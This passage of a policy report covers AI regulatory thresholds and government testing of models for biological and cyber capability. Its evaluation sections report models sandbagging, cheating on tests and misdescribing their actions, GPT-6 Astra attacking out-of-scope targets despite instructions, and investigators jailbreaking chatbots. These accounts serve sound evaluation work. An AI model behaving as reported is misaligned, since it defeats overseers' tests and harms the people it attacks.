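Epoch AI's survey, which runs to about mid-2025, lists 33 models estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more and another 22 that Epoch AI believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The lower EU figure of 10²³ FLOP covers far more models, at least 324 by Epoch AI's count in May 2025. Very few had reached 10²⁶. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. The survey lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but marks that estimate as speculative.

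These counts go out of date quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described 10²⁶ as above the frontier in March 2025, a month after Grok-3 came out. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast counts only models notable for their performance, influence or cost, so the full number could be higher.

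In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, or tenfold in about 18 months. If that holds, raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would delay the crowding of models above it by only a year and a half.

European governments have been arguing about such a change since at least 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who often warns about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and its *General FAQ* says it must do so when technology requires it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an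 internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the other criteria for identifying systemic risk. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models looked likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models.

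### The case against counting compute

The most basic objection is that developers keep improving their data, training methods and model designs, which raises capability without raising total compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss it. Some researchers want to measure "effective compute", which adjusts the total for such gains. But regulators would then have to estimate how efficient each developer's methods are, and the measure would lose the simplicity that made compute attractive.

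Epoch AI's survey contains some evidence that strong models already fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably under it because they are small. Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba, was trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its benchmark scores suggested 1.5 × 10²⁵. That gap is within the method's usual error, so it is weak evidence by itself. These examples show that the threshold does not cleanly separate strong models from weak ones, but they do not show that the models were dangerous.

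Distillation is a more serious problem, because the developer can see the threshold and plan around it. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a copy with 8 billion parameters. Training the copy takes about 10²³ FLOP, and generating the data takes 1.6 × 10²⁴, at 2 operations per parameter for each token. The copy's total is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, or a sixth of the EU threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large model do not count, because the Commission expressly excludes the training of parent models in distillation. One argument for the exclusion is that a company distilling another firm's model may not know how much compute the original took. But the exclusion lets through the same kind of small, capable copy that the parameter minimum missed in the 2023 definition.

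Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, poses a different problem. Hacker and colleagues cite work arguing that advances in reinforcement learning, along with better efficiency, had undermined the EU's method before officials had properly put it into practice. The EU does count this compute, at least when it directly updates the model. But a given number of operations spent practising a skill such as breaking into computers may add more danger than the same number spent predicting ordinary text, and a single total doesn't reflect that difference. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* addresses this by capping training after the initial run at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training as a whole.

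Finally, training compute doesn't include the compute used to run a model after training. A model can do better if users let it reason through a problem in many steps, or make a thousand attempts and keep the best. An attacker with a large budget may therefore get much more out of a model than the developer saw in a quick test.

### Compute as a filter

Many supporters of compute thresholds accept these objections but see compute only as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests compute is most useful as an initial metric for this purpose. Toh and Jain propose sorting AI systems into tiers of access, with compute setting "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute can move a system into a stricter tier, but low compute cannot move it out of one if tests show it is dangerous. The Commission calls compute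 an imperfect proxy but the most suitable option for now.

Using training compute only to decide which models to test is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, because a false alarm then takes only some of the developer's time. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, such as distilled copies of larger ones, because the screen does not select models below the threshold for testing. In the EU, the Commission can still designate such a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 includes no similar power to add a smaller model.

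Existing laws also use compute to impose duties, not just to choose whom to test. In the EU, the duties begin once a model meets the threshold, and a developer that disputes the presumption must comply while the Commission considers its arguments. France and Germany would have had less reason to complain about a threshold that only triggered an evaluation.

### Capability and developer size as alternatives

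A law can instead base its duties directly on what a model can do, as Executive Order 14409 does for cyber ability. Toh and Jain rank three measures by rising accuracy and cost: training compute, benchmark scores, and tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. Benchmarks are fairly cheap, but developers may accidentally train on the questions, and a benchmark stops being informative once most strong models get nearly everything right. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reports that the European Commission's research arm published six studies, with subjects including safety benchmarks and the use of a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

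A capability trigger tracks the danger that governments care about more closely than a compute threshold does, but officials still have to choose which models to test. By the time a finished model fails a test, a thief could also have already copied its weights. It makes sense to use compute for early notice and capability tests to decide whether to designate a model.

Other thresholds are based on the developer's finances. SB 1047's $100 million training-cost condition would have exempted academics and small companies, but as computing gets cheaper, a model trained with the same amount of compute can fall below a fixed dollar threshold. On the Commission's assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 56 million hours of H100 time. That costs $112 million at $2 an hour, so the bill would have applied, but at $1.50 an hour the same model would have cost $84 million and been exempt.

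SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, and a large company cannot avoid the threshold by making its models smaller. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a new laboratory with rich investors and no customers could train a model as capable as any on the market and still fall below the threshold.

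A threshold based on total AI research spending would cover that laboratory. If the duties applied to all of a company's models, the threshold would also solve much of the distillation problem, because a company that spends billions on large models would still be covered when it released a small copy. It would not cover an outsider with a modest budget who distilled the same model.

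## Tests of biological, chemical and cyber capability

A government that designates models by what they can do needs someone to test them. Test methods range from exam questions, which a computer can mark in minutes, to laboratory trials that occupy more than a hundred people for weeks. The quickest methods are also the least like a real attack, so it makes sense to give every candidate model the quick tests and reserve the longer ones for models that do well.

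### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Evaluators can test a model with a set of hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has two private question sets, one for chemistry and one for biology, that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts have a baseline score of 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, according to AISI. In 2024, a model outscored people with biology doctorates for the first time. By the end of 2025, the best models scored far higher than people with doctorates in biology, and chemistry scores were also rising quickly.

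A model that scores low on questions about laboratory technique probably can't guide a beginner through an experiment, so officials can assign their testing staff to other work. A high score justifies a closer look but not much more. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write these questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

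Expert red-teaming costs more because it takes skilled people's time. Specialists try to make a model or product do something harmful, adjusting their approach as they learn. In 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two new security flaws and initially thought attackers could not exploit them. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time.

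If the team had stopped a little earlier, it would have reported two harmless bugs. When red-teamers find nothing, officials should ask who tried, for how long and with what access. A successful attempt is stronger evidence because the testers can demonstrate it, but it shows what a few experts achieved, and a beginner might never achieve the same result. In this case CAISI was testing a product's security, but American and British testers have also red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

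In a simulated task, the model does the work itself in an environment that the testers control. Simulated tasks suit cybersecurity because a simulated company network can run the same software as a real one, and a program can check whether the model reached its goal. A high score means the model can complete the task under those conditions without a skilled person to guide it. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed at an early step that has little to do with the ability being tested.

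Biology has fewer tasks that a computer can check from start to finish, but building software is one of them. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers require identity checks for access to such tools, but these checks would achieve little if an agent could recreate a tool from the paper describing it.

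Randomised trials with people are the slowest and most expensive method. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and the rest to use tools that were already available, then compare how many in each group succeed. The difference is the model's uplift, for which the other methods give only indirect evidence. If the group with the model does much better, a government has strong evidence of a risk. If the groups do equally well, the strength of the evidence against a risk depends heavily on how many people took part and how many succeeded in either group.

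### Safeguards off and safeguards on

AISI switches off the developers' cyber filters in its capability tests. AISI says it can do this because it is a trusted testing partner, and that it does so to find out what the underlying model can do. OpenAI gives the same purpose in its account of an AISI test of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a filtered model fails a task, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or refused. Results with safeguards off were also the ones that counted under the 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model.

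Evaluators test models with safeguards active to measure how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. They can count refused requests or time how long experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI's experts needed minutes with earlier models and several hours with later ones, but found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

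OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% of attempts on Astra worked. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI can close an account after a few of them, so refusal rates are easiest to interpret alongside information about monitoring.

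Test results with safeguards on and off matter differently for closed and open-weight models. If a model does very well on a dangerous task with safeguards off but gives almost no help with them on, its developer could have a reasonable case for selling access through its own servers, but not for publishing the weights. For open-weight models, testers would ideally also try some fine-tuning. AISI assessed protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data, and found that the filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning, a weakness that testing the models only as published would not have revealed.

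### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with complex biology in a physical laboratory. The researchers, most of them at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

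The participants attempted five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model the steps a scientist takes to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could retry as often as they liked. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

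Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but does little to rule out a moderate one.

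Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, meaning that AI makes success more likely. If 20% of beginners would complete a task without AI, the central estimate implies that 28% would complete it with AI, and the ends of the interval imply about 15% and 52%.

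Officials should give this estimate less weight than a preregistered result, because the researchers decided to use it after seeing how few people had finished. However, they used a standard method to choose among several statistical models, and the other models gave similar pooled estimates.

AI helped most with getting started. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but got them right about as often as the other group, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials.

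The participants' habits also explain part of the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it is easier to learn what healthy cells look like from a video than from text. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, and the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

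Models that outscore people with doctorates on written questions did little to help beginners complete the whole sequence. A government that designated a model based only on its score on those questions could badly overestimate how much it would help a beginner.

A government could also misread the trial as reassurance. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and GPT-5 became available to them just two weeks before the end. Anyone judging a model released in late 2026 has to extrapolate from systems more than a year older. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. But it could overstate the risk in other ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. A real attacker would find each of these steps harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating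 their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

Earlier studies of uplift are harder to compare. According to Hong and colleagues, most public ones tested whether people could find information or write a plan. The few that included laboratory work, among them one by Anthropic in 2025, were small (ten participants or fewer), short, or both. In the larger trial, AI helped most in the early stages of a project. A planning study measures those stages, so it could show substantial uplift even if the model made little difference to how many people finished. The uplift in such a result is real, but officials should not assume that the same ratio applies to producing a finished weapon.

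### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests cyber ability in two main ways. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. In larger simulations called cyber ranges, it has to take over a whole network, which involves many linked steps across many machines.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

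AISI published more results the following month in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A later checkpoint (a newer snapshot) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. The later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of improvement, because the earlier checkpoint had always got stuck in the office computers that come before the industrial ones. An official who designates a model based on one checkpoint may need to test the model again.

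A much harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December 2026. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the earlier ranges, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

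| Simulated network | Model | AISI's report | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
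| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11, after a fault cut a twelfth short |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A government worried about many attackers at once should consider these prices as well as the success rate.

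Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also found a large gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If that pattern holds, officials who restrict a closed model for its cyber ability have perhaps half a year before anyone can download one with similar ability.

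### How fast the scores rise

AISI also measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It assigns each capture-the-flag task the time a human expert would need, then calculates what it calls the model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

If time horizons grow exponentially, they follow a simple formula:

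L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here L₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated d at 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9. At that rate a test result is badly out of date after six months, because the best new models can handle tasks 2.4 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

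These numbers involve a good deal of guesswork. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the later Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could no longer use the tasks to measure its limit. The trend also depends on a few models, although the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one of them is left out.

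Other groups also found fast growth using different tasks, which is a better reason to believe in it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months from data collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests models on general software tasks. None of these groups has shown how long the growth will continue.

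### What a simulated network leaves out

Unlike real companies' networks, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders watching for intruders and responding to them, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded from its April tests that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

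Zero Energy fills some of these gaps because its machines have automated protection, but it still has no security team. AISI's testers had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network is small, has no real users or old, forgotten equipment, and doesn't rely on the cloud services that most organisations now use. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them any passwords. Future versions will test models from both outside and inside the network.

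The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the range's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance to a hospital with old computers and no security staff on duty at night.

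AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A model that works alone could in principle give an unskilled person the abilities of an expert team, but it might add less for a team that already has those abilities. AISI thinks human guidance, better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results, so the scores from these tests are best read as a minimum for these models. The American threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, so it is unknown whether any of them would cross it.

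### Why a score can be too low

Testers can underestimate a model if they don't get its best work out of it, which is called poor elicitation. The simplest cause is a low token limit. AISI's time-horizon estimates allow a model 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models are comparable. In the spring of 2026, its cyber ranges allowed up to 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later showed that raising such limits changes how capable a model looks and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

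The obvious correction is to publish scores at several budgets, including one as large as a serious attacker could afford. AISI has released a protocol for elicitation experiments and a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough, which leaves more computing time for uncertain results. In trials with people, better elicitation would mean more training for the participants, which Hong and colleagues suggest for future studies.

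A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. It could deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or be more careful than usual. The signs of a test can be hard to hide. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent work, even though AISI had taken some precautions against this.

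Evaluators make test environments more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise them, and check transcripts for signs that a model has recognised a test. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. These measures help little if a model recognises a test but the transcript shows no sign of it, so a low score on a dangerous task is more suspect when the same model shows closely related skills on other tests.

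### Why a score can be too high

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Common examples are searching the internet for the answer and probing the testing software. If a model finds the answer to a hacking test online, its result may overstate its hacking skill.

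All five models AISI examined tried to cheat in some of their cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the cheating rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that each developer's training methods matter more. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

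AISI corrects for cheating mainly by reading the transcripts by hand and running a second AI model that flags suspicious actions. As far as it knows, its published results contain no undetected cheating. Asking the models whether they cheated doesn't work well, because they did not reliably admit it and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Manual review is slow and may take longer than the test itself, which could be a problem for a government that wants an answer within a few weeks.

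AISI has allowed internet access in some cyber tests because a human attacker would have it. But access also gives models more ways to cheat and to act against real targets, as agents did in one AISI test in July 2026. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, which made the test safer and its result easier to trust, but somewhat less realistic.

### Tests that run out and tests by the developer

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models get nearly everything right, can still confirm that a new model has reached a known level. Benchmarks can saturate quickly. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try.

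When models score near the maximum on a test, evaluators usually make the test harder. AISI plans to do this by adding active defences to its cyber ranges. Officials then need to revise any threshold set on the old benchmark, or every new model will cross it. They can also leave some room for error when they set a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises a margin of safety because estimates of risk are uncertain, and describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. However, a saturated test leaves no room for a margin because models already score near the maximum.

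Developers run many of the tests themselves. They know their models best and can start before anyone else has access. But they also choose the tasks, how much effort to put into the tests and which results to publish, and a worrying result could delay a product. Even outside testers often depend on the developer for access.

Hong and colleagues show one way to limit such influence. An industry group of AI developers helped fund their trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. The researchers also publicly registered their main measure before they began, so nobody could later replace it with one that gave a more convenient result. Governments can go further by writing their own tests, keeping the questions private and running the tests on their own computers. AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed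 the leading American closed models on cyber ability.

### Tests for loss of human control

Tests of whether a model could escape human control are less mature than tests of biology or cyber skill. Some measure ability, such as AISI's tests of whether an agent can copy itself to other machines or break out of a sealed environment. Others measure whether a model exceeds its instructions when it has the opportunity.

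In September 2026, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its cyber filters off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on simulated targets outside the permitted scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed them after AISI clarified the limits in the instructions. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have known it was in a simulation.

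OpenAI reported better results from its own tests. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, it describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well in routine programming and badly in a hacking exercise. An official who saw only OpenAI's results would therefore have had a much more favourable view of the model.

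Researchers disagree about how much such tests can prove. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts an earlier AISI report that criticised many studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The September results avoid some of these faults by comparing several models in the same simulation, but they still require interpretation. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval. Evaluators might disagree about whether to count such a run as a loss of control or attribute the attack to the reply.

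## Judging when a capability is a significant risk

GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in every attempt, but an official can't predict from that result alone how many more hospitals or banks criminals will break into next year. The risk also depends on who would misuse the model, what they can already do without it, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would cause. Safeguards and defences then remove some of that risk. Most of these factors concern people and institutions, so the staff who test models can supply only part of the information an official needs.

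### From a test score to expected harm

NIST's second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance for developers, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be. For deliberate attacks over a year, a simple version is:

R = A × p × H

Here R is the expected harm, A is the number of serious attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the average harm from a successful attack. An official would estimate R for a world with the model and a world without it. The difference is the model's marginal risk.

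A model raises the chance that an attack succeeds if it corrects an attacker's mistakes, and it raises the harm from a successful attack if it helps a skilled group design something worse than existing weapons. It can also increase the number of attempts, because people who thought an attack was beyond them may decide to try. Capability tests mostly provide evidence about the chance of success. Officials have much less evidence about the number of attempts, although doubling it doubles the expected harm, just as doubling the chance of success does.

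NIST asks developers to estimate likelihood and impact separately for each "threat profile", in numbers where possible. A profile describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. NIST also asks developers to consider how many such attackers exist, what they want, which other tools they have, and which physical barriers and public defences they face.

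The draft's appendix on chemical and biological weapons suggests profiles for an organised violent group with some funding, a single scientist with advanced training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The same model can help one of these a lot and another very little, since a trained virologist may already know everything a chatbot could explain.

NIST divides the barriers attackers face into technical, operational and motivational ones. Models can most readily lower technical barriers, for example by explaining a laboratory method. Models cannot supply equipment, although they may suggest substitutes. They may also lower motivational barriers by making a complex project look manageable or by reducing the need for accomplices. NIST expects developers to get much of their information about attackers from government, because companies don't have intelligence services.

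Even an observed request can be hard to classify. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application to study chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants proposed to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to work at a military research institute, which made Anthropic more suspicious. An official estimating A would have to decide whether to count this request as an attempt.

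The developer then estimates the residual risk, which is what remains with safeguards in place. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's biological safeguards in one attempt at 6.2%. Attackers can retry, so an official can't simply multiply the expected harm by 0.062. But someone who needs help with twenty different problems has to get past the safeguards many times, which gives the developer more chances to notice.

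Defences outside the model also lower the risk. Companies that sell custom DNA can screen orders, and health agencies can detect an outbreak early. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI, so officials should include them when estimating both the risk with the model and the risk without it.

NIST does not define an unacceptable level of misuse risk. Its first draft asked each developer to set one for every threat profile. The second asks developers to match their mitigations to the capabilities they expect, in light of their own "risk tolerances", and suggests a larger margin of safety for more severe or less certain risks. Two developers could therefore follow the guidance, reach the same risk estimate and make opposite decisions about release.

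### Marginal risk in the NTIA report

NTIA had to decide in 2024 whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. After receiving 332 public comments, it set out its reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met all of these conditions:

- The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
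- The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other AI models and for technologies such as search engines.
- The risk comes from future open models and goes beyond what already released weights make possible.

The last condition exists because nobody can recall published weights. If criminals can already download a model that writes good malware, blocking a second, equally capable model achieves little. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another that is equally unsafe.

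By this standard, there was little evidence of significant risk in 2024. NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, helped more with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It added that knowing how to design a weapon may not be the hardest part of making one. In cybersecurity, it thought attackers might gain most in the near term from using AI for phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

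NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep restrictions available in case the risk grew. Restrictions would certainly have hindered researchers, small companies and defenders, while their benefit was speculative, so monitoring was a sensible choice. But NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after a developer had released the model.

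The argument has changed most for cyberattacks. NTIA's short-term concern was phishing emails, but some models can now complete an entire simulated intrusion, which is a far greater capability. The argument has changed less for biology, where the trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped beginners complete the full laboratory sequence.

NTIA suggested that officials could watch the leading closed models for early warning, because open models would probably match them "within months or years". AISI more recently estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. This makes closed models a better warning signal than NTIA could assume, but leaves officials less time to act.

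The American decisions of 2026 also raised a different question from NTIA's comparison of open and closed release, because they concerned closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials need to know what such a model adds to the tools attackers already have, however the developer releases it.

The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to using existing models as the comparison, calling it a "slippery slope". If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, and officials approve each because 10% is small, the risk after ten models is about 2.6 times the original level. The paper also points out that companies can withdraw closed models, so a dangerous one need not become a permanent part of the baseline.

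Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, would show how much successive models have added in total. But it would exaggerate what officials can achieve by stopping the eleventh model if the first ten are free to download. It makes sense to calculate both this total and the increase over existing open models. The total is better for deciding how much to spend on defences, while the increase over open models is better for judging whether restricting a particular model would help.

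Investigators can easily leave the baseline out, as they did in a recent American test. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators bypassed each platform's safeguards within 12 hours of testing. They used two of the platforms to plan a bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the power grid, and GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

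GAO's trials are good evidence that determined users can get past the safeguards, but poor evidence of marginal risk. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and MeriTalk mentions no comparison group that planned the same attacks without AI. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. A better test would also have given the same assignment to a second group of equally skilled investigators with only a search engine.

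### An illustrative calculation

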